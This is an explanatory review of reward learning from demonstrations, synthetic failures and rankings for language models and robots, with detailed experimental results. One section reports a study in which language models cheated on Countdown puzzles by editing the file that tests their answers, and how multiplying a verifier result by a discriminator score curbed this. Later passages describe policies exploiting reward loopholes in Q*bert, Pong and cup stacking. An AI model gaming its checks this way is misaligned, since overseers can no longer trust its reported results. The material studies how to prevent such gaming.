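| Expert's style | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30 | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 + 6 = 42 |
| Model's style | 12 + 12 + 12 is 36. Taking away 6 leaves 30. | 3 + 12 is 15. Taking away 6 leaves 9. |

Both styles appear in both columns, so style alone no longer predicts the label. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a program makes the corrupted copies by flipping signs, changing numbers or swapping the final answer with an earlier number. For MedReason (medical questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects), ChatGPT-5.2 writes plausible reasoning that leads to each wrong option.

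The critic reads the solution and gives a probability D that it is good, without writing any reasoning. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is 2.2 when D is 0.9, 0 when D is 0.5 and −2.2 when D is 0.1. Fanconi and colleagues tried scoring every token, every fifteenth token and only the last token. Scoring only the last token was usually best for training. The table compares this last-token version with SFT on the expert's full reasoning and with reinforcement learning from a true correctness check.

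| Test and model | SFT | R-AIRL | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
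| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL was far ahead of SFT on GSM8K. Its leads on the other two tests were all under 2 points, less than the margin of error, and SFT did better on both with Llama. Both methods solved less than 5% of problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Scoring every token was riskier, and it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K to 38.4%.

The verifier did better in all nine cases. On tests with short answers, checking whether an attempt matches the expert's answer is almost the same as checking whether it is correct, so R-AIRL already has nearly all the information a verifier would use. An engineer who only wants a better policy could reward agreement directly, without the critic.

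The critic is more useful for judging solutions after training. When Fanconi and colleagues used it to choose the best of 16 attempts, accuracy rose in 26 of 27 combinations of model, test and scoring method. The largest gain was 17 points, but it came from the policy that had dropped to 38.4%, and the result was still below SFT. For the best GSM8K policies, the gains were between 1.5 and 3 points.

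Another experiment, with a 3B model on GSM8K, separates the effects of sorting and corruption. When all of the model's attempts were marked as bad, the policy reached 31%. Sorting them by their answers raised this to 56%. Adding corrupted copies made almost no difference to the policy, but it made the critic better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, raising its AUROC from 0.77 to as much as 0.85. The gain from choosing among 16 attempts rose from 8 points to as much as 18. With all the corruptions, the correlation between the reward and the solution's format fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

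Corrupted copies can also teach the critic where a solution goes wrong. In the pencil example, the expert's solution and its corrupted copy have opposite labels but are identical up to the plus sign. A well-trained critic should favor neither label until it reaches that sign, where its score should drop. Fanconi and colleagues inserted single errors into correct solutions and looked for the largest drop in the token scores. Depending on the model, that drop was within one token of the error 48% to 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The test errors were changed signs and numbers, like those in the critic's training data, so the result doesn't show how well the critic would locate a mistaken assumption or a missing step.

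### Adding a critic to a verifier

A critic that recognises the expert's style provides a good reward for style if something else checks correctness. VARL, the method that Damani and colleagues used for bug fixes, multiplies the result of the correctness check (1 or 0) by the discriminator's score. They also tested whether this prevents cheating, using a version of Countdown in which the model can edit the file that tests its solution. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them contained cheating.

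Models trained with SFT and then only on the test result cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty holding them near the SFT model. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

Damani and colleagues suggest that once the model cheats often, cheating becomes easy to recognise as the model's work. If half of the model's passing submissions cheat and a tenth of the demonstrations do, the best discriminator scores cheating at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest solution at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64.

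| Submission | Test result × score | Test result + score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Cheating | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Honest but wrong, with a score of 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

Adding the two rewards still gives cheating almost twice as much reward as an honest failure, while multiplying them gives cheating little. In the experiments, multiplying worked much better than adding on this task, but the choice made little difference for bug fixes, where there was no such shortcut.

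Damani and colleagues used the same approach for short stories, with a language model's preference in place of a correctness check. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the preference alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but over half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones. VARL kept the mix of tones and styles much closer to that of human writers.

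## Making failures out of successful robot recordings

A program can corrupt a written solution by flipping a sign, as Fanconi and colleagues did with school arithmetic. Robot failures are harder to produce because someone has to film a robot dropping or spilling something. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) write in *Position* that laboratories rarely keep the failures they record, because behavioural cloning requires expert behaviour. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, consists mostly of successes.

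Several research groups therefore create the missing failure examples using only the recordings of successes. Adding noise to a trained policy also produces worse behaviour, but that requires a policy that can act.

### One recording of a spoon

Suppose a 10-second video shows a robot following the instruction "put the spoon on the plate". The gripper has grasped the spoon by 4 seconds, moved it over the plate by 8, and put it down by 10. The labels below run from 0 to 1 unless marked as scores out of 5.

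| Method | Training example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The video up to 6 seconds | 0.6 |
| Task stage | The video up to 6 seconds, halfway through carrying | 0.6, if carrying usually takes up the time from 40% to 80% of the task |
| Playing backwards | The video up to 7 seconds, then in reverse back to 3 seconds | Rises to 0.7, then falls to 0.3 |
| Cutting short | The video up to 6 seconds, presented as a finished attempt | Perhaps 2 out of 5 |
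| Wrong instruction | The whole video with "put the spoon in the mug" | 0, or perhaps 3 out of 5 for moving the right object |

### Grading by time or by stage

Elapsed time is a reasonable measure of progress if all recordings have about the same length and pace, but recordings of T-shirt folding vary in both. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *SARM* that a fully flattened shirt could get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took.

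In their method, people mark where each stage of the task begins and ends. SARM then works out the average share of the time that each stage takes across all recordings, and labels each moment with

average share of all earlier stages + average share of this stage × fraction of this stage completed.

Suppose grasping the spoon takes 40% of the time on average, carrying it 40% and putting it down 20%. In a clumsy 20-second recording, the gripper might need 14 seconds to grasp the spoon. Labeling by elapsed time would give that moment 0.7, while SARM gives it 0.4, the same as in the faster recording.

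Chen and colleagues used the resulting reward model to improve behavioural cloning. In training their policy, they gave more weight to demonstrated actions after which the model predicted progress, and little or none to the rest. The table shows how often each policy folded a shirt.

| Training | From a flattened shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all 200 hours of demonstrations | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
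| Cloning the 20 hours of recordings that took under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Cloning weighted by a ReWiND reward model | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Cloning weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Plain cloning had no access to the stage marks, so part of SARM's advantage comes from extra human knowledge about the task.

When labels only ever rise, a network can predict them by counting frames and ignoring what the frames show. To prevent this, *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) marks only the first frame's position. Marking every frame's position instead raised the rank correlation between the network's scores and time from 0.79 to 0.85 on successful demonstrations of new tasks. But it lowered the correlation for ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from 0.82 to 0.71.

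### Playing a success backwards

ReWiND also penalizes the reward model for estimating progress by counting frames. It picks a random moment i in a recording of T frames, plays the video up to that point, and then appends some of the frames in reverse. After t reversed frames, the label is (i − t)/T. In the rewound spoon video, the robot seems to carry the spoon most of the way to the plate, bring it back, and let go of it where it started. ReWiND also pairs videos with unrelated instructions and labels every frame 0.

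Removing rewinding lowered ReWiND's correlation for ranking attempts from 0.82 to 0.56. SARM also uses rewinding, and it correctly sorted 35 of 36 real T-shirt attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. A version trained without rewinding sorted 30 correctly and rated attempts too highly. The two versions had almost the same error on human demonstrations, so testing on successes alone would not have revealed the difference.

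Zhang and colleagues then used ReWiND to train a two-armed robot on five tasks. An hour of practice per task raised average success from 12% to 68%. The same practice with an older reward model, VLC, raised it from 8% to 10%. A person told the robot when it had succeeded, and each success earned a bonus. In simulation, policies trained on that bonus alone almost never succeeded at new tasks, while policies that also received ReWiND's learned progress scores reached 79% success.

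### RoboReward's pipeline

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) make failures out of successful recordings by cutting videos short and changing their instructions. Their reward model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes video as well as text, and it gives each finished attempt one score. The spoon examples here are invented.

| Score | Meaning | Spoon example |
|---|---|---|
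| 1 | No change that helps with the task | The gripper never touches the spoon |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | The spoon is in the air, far from the plate |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement is unmet | The spoon lies on the table beside the plate |
| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet | The spoon rests on the edge of the plate |
| 5 | Every requirement is met | The spoon lies on the plate |

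Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 recordings from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment and gave them all a 5. They added RoboArena, a collection of attempts by robot policies that people had scored from 0 to 100, and converted those scores to the same scale. RoboArena contains real failures, so RoboReward's full training set isn't positive-only data. The negatives for Open X-Embodiment come from a pipeline with five steps:

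1. A small language model corrects spelling and grammar in the original instruction.
2. A VLM describes the video in detail.
3. A language model writes new instructions that the video fulfils only partly or not at all. "Put the spoon in the mug" might earn a 3, and "wipe the plate" a 1.
4. A program cuts the video at early, middle and late points, and keeps the original instruction.
5. A VLM checks every new example and discards it if the instruction doesn't suit the scene or the score doesn't fit the scale.

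The last step matters because an edit doesn't always produce a failure. If the robot rests for the final two seconds, cutting them still leaves a recording of a complete success.

The dataset has 45,072 training, 6,232 validation and 2,831 test examples, and no task description appears in more than one set. People checked every test example. The pipeline is too slow to score a robot while it practises, so Lee and colleagues used its output to fine-tune two versions of the VLM Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

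### Results for 22 models

The test compared these two models with 20 other VLMs. The table gives the average distance between a model's score and the correct one, so lower is better.

| Rank | Model | Whole test | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
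| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 16 | Qwen3-VL 4B, before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

RoboReward 8B only slightly outperformed GPT-5 mini, and its accuracy varied between robots. On recordings from one two-armed robot, it was off by an average of 1.39 points.

Lee and colleagues also retrained the 4B model without some of the generated negatives.

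| Training data | Error on whole test | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No generated negatives at all | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Without generated negatives, fine-tuning made the model worse than it had been before (1.032). Every remaining example from Open X-Embodiment had a score of 5, so the model probably learned to give high scores to any video that didn't look like RoboArena. That would make it similar to the classifier that accepts everything, even though the training data included thousands of real attempts by another robot.

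The generated negatives did not improve results on RoboArena's real failures. They helped only on the rest of the test, where the same pipeline had produced the failures. Lee and colleagues conclude that a general reward model needs negatives from many robots and scenes, not just real failures from one platform. The ablation supports this conclusion for generated failures, but it doesn't show how well the model would recognise real failures on those other robots.

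Lee and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. They started with a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it with DSRL, a reinforcement learning method that leaves the original policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it. They compared three sources of reward on two new tasks, with 20 trials for each result.

| Reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
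| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging success | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was good enough to train on, but nobody ran the robot with the versions trained without generated negatives, so the trials don't isolate what those negatives contributed.

### Why a five-point scale

Before building the dataset, Lee and colleagues tested which form of reward is easiest to learn and use. They worked with three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated robot arm tasks. The simulator's own measurements supplied three kinds of label for each attempt:

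- 1 for success and 0 for failure
- a continuous progress score between 0 and 1
- the same progress score sorted into five levels.

They fine-tuned a VLM to predict each kind of label from video, then used its predictions as the reward for DSRL, with three runs for each condition. The two learned progress rewards, one continuous and one with five levels, trained policies nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal. The learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. The five-level reward worked almost as well as the continuous one, and people find five levels easier to apply consistently.

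The true signal in this comparison was binary, so a success-or-failure reward is good enough when it is always right. When the reward is learned, mistakes probably do more harm in a binary model than in a five-level one. If a binary model labels a failure as a success, the policy gets the full reward, whereas a five-level model that is off by one level shifts the reward by only a quarter of the range.

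Lee and colleagues then trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy, including the original VLM and checkpoints from different stages of fine-tuning. A reward model's accuracy on new attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the final success of the policy trained with it.

The simulator could grade failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the Robomimic results are evidence for graded signals, not for learning a reward from successes alone.

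### Comparing whole recordings

Real failures are hard to label with progress, because someone would have to judge how far along the robot was at every moment before and after it dropped the spoon. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using comparisons. Its model predicts progress on successful recordings, and also predicts which of two recordings better fulfils an instruction. For a failed recording, it is enough to know that a successful one is better. Other pairs compare a normal video with a rewound one, or a video of the right task with a video of a different task.

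The training set has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. Liang and colleagues trained versions of the model without some of the ingredients to find out what each contributed. The table shows how well the final scores ranked attempts at the same task, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Training | New simulated tasks | New real robots and scenes |
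|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons added, but no failed recordings | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Failed recordings added | 0.92 | 0.64 |

On real robots, about two thirds of the total improvement came before the model was trained on any recorded failures. This is some of the best evidence that making failures out of successful recordings works. All three versions of the model tracked time almost equally well on successful recordings, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.95, so that common test would not have distinguished them.

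Liang and colleagues also trained a real robot with Robometer and with RoboReward 4B. On a single-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. Its training data paired many videos with wrong instructions, but in all of those videos the robot did something competently.

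### Failures that editing leaves out

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) review these edits in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and find that each misses something about real failures. A rewound video shows a spoon gliding back to its starting place, while a dropped spoon falls and bounces. A shortened video teaches the model to give an unfinished attempt partial credit, but it doesn't show anything going wrong. Swapping the instruction changes only the words that accompany a successful scene. When a real robot fails by putting the spoon beside the plate, the instruction is correct and one detail of the scene is wrong.

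Their survey includes a test of 27 reward models and general-purpose VLMs on 1,117 videos of robot policies. RoboReward 4B was good at identifying complete successes. The top tenth of attempts by its scores contained about twice as many as a random selection would. But it detected only 4% of the moments when the robot lost progress, partly because its five-point scale is too coarse to register most changes. Robometer detected 26%. General-purpose VLMs detected drops more easily than placements in the wrong spot, which look like progress unless the model checks the instruction. Specialised models such as Robometer detected wrong placements more often, but none detected more than half.

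By this time, general-purpose models had also improved. On the ranking measure used in the table above, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.70 on finished attempts, compared with 0.47 for Robometer and 0.31 for RoboReward 4B.

Tian and colleagues argue that reward models need recordings of real bad behaviour. They tested three reward models, including ReWiND, on RoboArena attempts that people had ranked. The models' rankings matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs for simple pick-and-place tasks, but only on 52% to 62% for tool use. Guessing would match 50%. In one video, a robot told to pour nuts onto a plate spilled some beside it, but the scores from two of the models kept rising.

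They then gave examples of failure to GVL, a method that asks a general-purpose VLM to estimate progress from shuffled frames. Written descriptions of typical failures helped little or not at all. Adding real failure videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding those videos with a score for every moment improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the tasks used in the test, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

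Tian and colleagues consider the objection that a reward model could simply output its uncertainty. They reply that the model's false positive rate is very hard to estimate from successes alone, because a false positive is a failure that the model classifies as a success. They still want researchers to supplement real failures with synthetic ones, especially when the failures are dangerous.

### Four ways to obtain failures

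It helps engineers to know which kind of failure recording to pay for. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four sources of failures on five tasks, including putting a spoon on a plate. The sources are listed from most to least expensive per recording.

| Source | How it works | Recordings collected per task |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding by hand | An operator moves the arm through a failure, resets the objects and replays the motion | 5 |
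| Policy attempts | A pretrained policy tries the task | 20 |
| Human video | A person fails on purpose, using their own hands | 20 |
| Simulation | A program alters one successful recording in a simulated copy of the scene | 30 |

The simulated failures also start from a success, but the simulator works out what physically happens after the change. If the program opens the gripper too early, the spoon falls, and if it shifts the target, the spoon lands beside the plate. The simulator then gives 0.2 points for each of about five milestones reached in order, such as touching the spoon, gripping it and lifting it. An attempt that drops the spoon after lifting it would score 0.6.

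Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used each source to adapt Robometer, which had already been trained on rewound videos, wrong instructions and real failures from other settings. They then used each version to train a real robot on three of the tasks: lid removal, pouring and cup stacking. Average success was 40% with the unadapted Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted versions, with the highest rate coming from guiding by hand.

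Much of the difference comes from the cup-stacking task, where reinforcement learning with the unadapted Robometer reduced the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer gave a progress score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything. In ordinary recordings, a stack appears mainly towards the end, so Robometer had probably learned to associate a stack with progress. A policy could then get about half of the progress score by leaving the cups alone. The reward also included a person's judgement of success, but this didn't prevent the drop in success.

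Something similar happened with pouring. In one failed attempt that should have scored 0.4, the unadapted model's score rose to 0.77 because the cup had moved in the right way. On lid removal, the unadapted reward already achieved 80% success, and the adapted versions ranged from 70% to 100%.

Each average covers 60 trials, so the best source led to 44 successes and the worst to 36. That gap is too small to rank the sources with confidence, but it suggests that failures that are easy to produce can be nearly as useful as those that take more effort. The adapted models also trained on successful recordings from the new scenes. No comparison includes a model adapted on those successes alone, so some of the improvement over the unadapted model may have come from training on the new scenes rather than on failures.

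More failures didn't always help. In tests on 250 recorded attempts, ten policy attempts per task worked as well as five hand-guided recordings, but twenty made Robometer worse than no adaptation. Simulated failures helped up to about ten per task and hurt at 25 or more. Larger sets also meant longer training, so the harm could come from the set size or the training length. With five simulated failures per task, untextured graphics worked as well as realistic ones, but with ten, only the realistic version improved the model.

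### Choosing a reward model without a robot

Reinforcement learning on a real robot is slow, so engineers would like to choose a reward model by its scores on recorded attempts. In the experiments by Thiruvenkadam and colleagues, these scores predicted training results only loosely. Across 15 combinations of reward model and task, how well a model ranked attempts had a correlation of 0.40 with the success of the policy it trained, and how well it detected success had a correlation of 0.24. Both correlations could be due to chance because there were so few combinations.

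Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 across reward models that ranged from untrained to fully trained, and such a wide range makes a strong correlation easier to find. Most of the models in the later study had already been trained extensively and differed only in a small final adaptation. Recorded attempts identified the one clearly broken reward, the unadapted Robometer on cup stacking, but were much less useful for choosing among the adapted versions.

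### Reusing recorded failures

Synthetic failures can also expand a small collection of real ones. *FailureGen* (2026) takes the robot's motion from a recorded failure, which rewinding and cutting successful recordings cannot supply, and transfers it to the setting of a successful recording. A world model, which generates video of what would follow from given actions, then produces the new scene. In a preliminary comparison, adding these videos to real data raised a failure detector's average precision, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.51. The detector found 33 of 36 failures, up from 28.

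## Adding rankings and comparisons to demonstrations

Recorded or synthetic failures help a reward model separate bad attempts from good ones. Rankings and comparisons can also show which of two successes is better, and place a near miss above a complete failure. Sometimes they indicate how to do better than the demonstrator.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives a three-action example, adapted here. A robot can put a spoon on a plate, on the table beside the plate or on the floor, and the expert always chooses the plate. The expert's behaviour is optimal under a reward of 1 for the plate and 0 for everything else, so the demonstrations can't rule that reward out. But if the robot later can't reach the plate, this reward is the same for the table and the floor. Ranking one recording of each outcome would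 have put the table above the floor.

Comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards quickly. In Brown and colleagues' analysis, each comparison is a random cut that removes about half of the remaining false rewards, so seven comparisons remove 99% of them. Real comparisons overlap much more. Ranking ten fast runs above ten slow ones produces 100 comparisons, but they mostly repeat the information that fast runs are better than slow ones.

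They also show that the trained policy must beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of optimal performance by more than a threshold, which grows with the error in the learned reward. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, so the best possible total is 100. An error of up to 0.01 per state adds 2 points to the threshold, and an error of up to 0.1 adds 20. The guarantee doesn't apply when the demonstrator is nearly perfect.

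### Learning from ranked recordings

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced an early method of this kind, T-REX. It works as follows:

1. Someone ranks a set of recordings from worst to best.
2. Training repeatedly picks two recordings and takes a short clip from each.
3. A neural network scores every moment in both clips, and the scores in each clip are summed.
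4. The Bradley-Terry loss raises the total for the clip from the better recording relative to the other.
5. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the learned scores.

Taking clips from a dozen recordings produces thousands of training pairs. Some of these pairs are mislabeled because a good recording can contain a poor moment.

Suppose three recordings show a robot crawling 1, 2 and 4 metres, and the reward is w points per metre. The gaps between their total rewards are w, 2w and 3w. With w = 0, each pair has a loss of 0.69, for a total of 2.08. With w = 1, the losses are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.05, for a total of 0.49. Training therefore produces a reward that increases with distance. With w = 1, a run of 10 metres would score 10, although no recording went beyond 4 metres. But a reward that stops increasing at 4 metres would fit the ranking equally well, so whether the reward keeps increasing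 beyond the best recording depends on how the network generalises.

Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings for each of eight Atari games, taken from successive stages of a policy's training. They called all the recordings demonstrations, though the early ones show poor play. They ranked the recordings by true score, then repeated the experiment with rankings from crowdworkers who compared pairs of videos.

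| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowdworkers' ranking | Crowdworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

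T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the crowdworkers' ranking. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse. When trained on recordings of novice human players ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best player in three games out of five.

A high score doesn't always mean that the reward model was accurate. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted true scores poorly, but the policy learned a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that no demonstration showed. In Pong, the reward model gave more reward for long games than for winning ones.

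A ranking doesn't always require human judgement. For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues also ranked recordings by when a policy produced them during training, on the assumption that later attempts are better. Trained with T-REX on its nine worst recordings, the simulated running robot HalfCheetah travelled 51 units with this ranking and 47 with the true ranking. The best of the nine recordings reached 12.5 units.

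### Making a ranking out of noise

D-REX, from the paper with the three-action example, needs neither a ranking nor recordings of varying quality. It clones the demonstrator and then makes the clone worse:

1. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the demonstrations.
2. The clone attempts the task at several noise levels. At a level of 0.25, it picks a random action a quarter of the time.
3. D-REX ranks every attempt with less noise above every attempt with more.
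4. The T-REX loss trains a reward model on this ranking, and reinforcement learning trains a new policy.

For Atari, Brown and colleagues made 20 attempts at each of five noise levels, from 0.02 to 1. If a clone picks the right action 80% of the time and there are many possible actions, a noise level of 0.5 reduces this to about 40%. Whatever becomes rarer as noise increases tends to get a higher reward, while anything equally common at every level need not affect the reward.

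D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. On HalfCheetah, it started from a single demonstration that scored 188 and reached 973, while the clone scored −116 and GAIL scored 85. GAIL did better than D-REX on Hopper, a one-legged robot. On Q*bert, D-REX again found a loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Across the other six Atari games, including Pong, it improved on the best demonstration by 39% on average. The demonstrations came from partly trained policies, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

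### When more noise is a poor guide

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show that this ignores how far apart the levels are. Given three attempts with 0%, 1% and 100% noise, the D-REX loss is lowest when the middle attempt's score is halfway between the other two, even though an attempt with 1% noise is usually almost as good as one with none. The loss would be lowest at the same point if the middle attempt had 50% noise.

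"Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression" reports that, across ten tasks, performance falls along an S-shaped curve as noise increases, and that the curve's position and steepness depend on the task. The paper's method, SSRR, first learns a rough reward with an adversarial method related to GAIL. It scores noisy attempts with this reward, fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and trains a new reward model to match the curve. The paper also varies the source of the noisy attempts. The table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards.

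| Task | D-REX, attempts by a clone | SSRR, attempts by a clone | D-REX, attempts by an adversarially trained policy | SSRR, attempts by an adversarially trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

On Hopper, both methods failed with the clone's attempts and worked with the other policy's, so the clone was the problem. On Ant, a four-legged robot, D-REX did badly with attempts from which SSRR learned an almost perfect reward, so the problem there was using only the order. Policies trained with SSRR earned between 2.6 and 3.4 times as much reward as the average demonstration, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. However, Chen and colleagues trained each policy on the best of five reward models, which they chose by comparing them with the true reward, and an engineer without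 a true reward couldn't do this.

Ranking demonstrations by noise can also put them in the wrong order. If a cloned policy gets stuck against a wall, a few random actions may free it, making the noisier attempt better. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains, and instead infers differences in expertise from demonstrations by several people. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), a follow-up to SSRR, replaces random noise with more systematic ways of making a policy worse. Ranking by noise would work particularly poorly for language models. Random tokens garble text, so the ranking would mostly teach a reward model to prefer fluent answers, whether or not they are correct.

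### One loss for several kinds of feedback

T-REX and D-REX only compare recordings that exist before the final policy starts training, so that policy can reach states that no recording contains. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which keeps adding the policy's new attempts to the training data. (This is a different Brown from the lead author of T-REX and D-REX.) LEOPARD combines ranked demonstrations, ranked failures and preference comparisons in a single loss.

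LEOPARD converts all this feedback into statements that one behaviour is better than another. Every demonstration ranks above every attempt by the policy, and every attempt ranks above every recorded failure. If someone has ranked the demonstrations or the failures among themselves, LEOPARD uses those rankings too. Comparisons put some of the policy's attempts in order. The loss then treats each behaviour x as a choice from a set that contains x and everything ranked below it:

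P(x) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + sum of exp(r) over everything ranked below x).

(This again leaves out a factor for how reliable the feedback is.) With only two behaviours, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Here is an example with two demonstrations, one attempt and one failure.

| Behaviour | Score | Ranked above | P | Loss, −log P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better demonstration | 3 | all the others | 0.70 | 0.36 |
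| Worse demonstration | 2 | the attempt and the failure | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Policy's attempt | 0 | the failure | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Failure | −1 | nothing | 1 | 0 |

The total loss is 0.85, compared with 3.18 if all four scores were equal. Brown and colleagues prove that if the total is below log 2, or about 0.69, no two behaviours can be in the wrong order.

They also explain why every demonstration has to outscore every attempt. Suppose someone demonstrates an excellent gait and a fair one, while the robot starts with a poor one. A looser loss, which only requires the demonstrations as a group to outscore the attempts, can be low even if the fair gait scores below the poor one, as long as the excellent gait scores very high. The robot will then stay with the poor gait if it has to pass through the fair one to reach the excellent one.

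Like GAIL, the strict rule can lead to scores that are too low for the policy's attempts. If the policy's attempt in the table scored 2.5, the total loss would be 1.71, so training would push that score down even if the attempt really was better than the worse demonstration.

### Exchanging demonstrations for comparisons

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks: controlling a running robot (Half Cheetah), controlling a four-legged robot (Ant), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and crossing a grid beside a cliff (Cliff Walking). No people took part. Policies trained on the true reward gave the demonstrations, and policies trained on its negative gave the failures. A program compared short clips and favoured the better one with a probability that depended on the difference in true reward.

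LEOPARD did better on all four tasks than two existing ways of combining demonstrations and comparisons when the data was half of each. On Half Cheetah it scored 5,650, while the usual method of learning a reward from demonstrations and then adjusting it with comparisons reached 1,540 at best. LEOPARD also used the ranking of the demonstrations, which the other methods couldn't use, so some of its lead comes from extra information.

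They then varied the mixture while keeping the amount of feedback roughly constant. For Half Cheetah, the options included 512 comparisons alone, eight demonstrations alone, and combinations such as 256 comparisons with four demonstrations. The table shows the average true reward over 16 runs.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
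| Demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Demonstrations and failures | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No mixture of demonstrations and comparisons was best on every task. Demonstrations alone were best on two tasks, and replacing half of them with comparisons changed the results on Half Cheetah, Cliff Walking and Ant by less than the uncertainty in the averages. But the demonstrations-only condition still included a ranking of the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't compare graded feedback with simply labeling demonstrations as acceptable.

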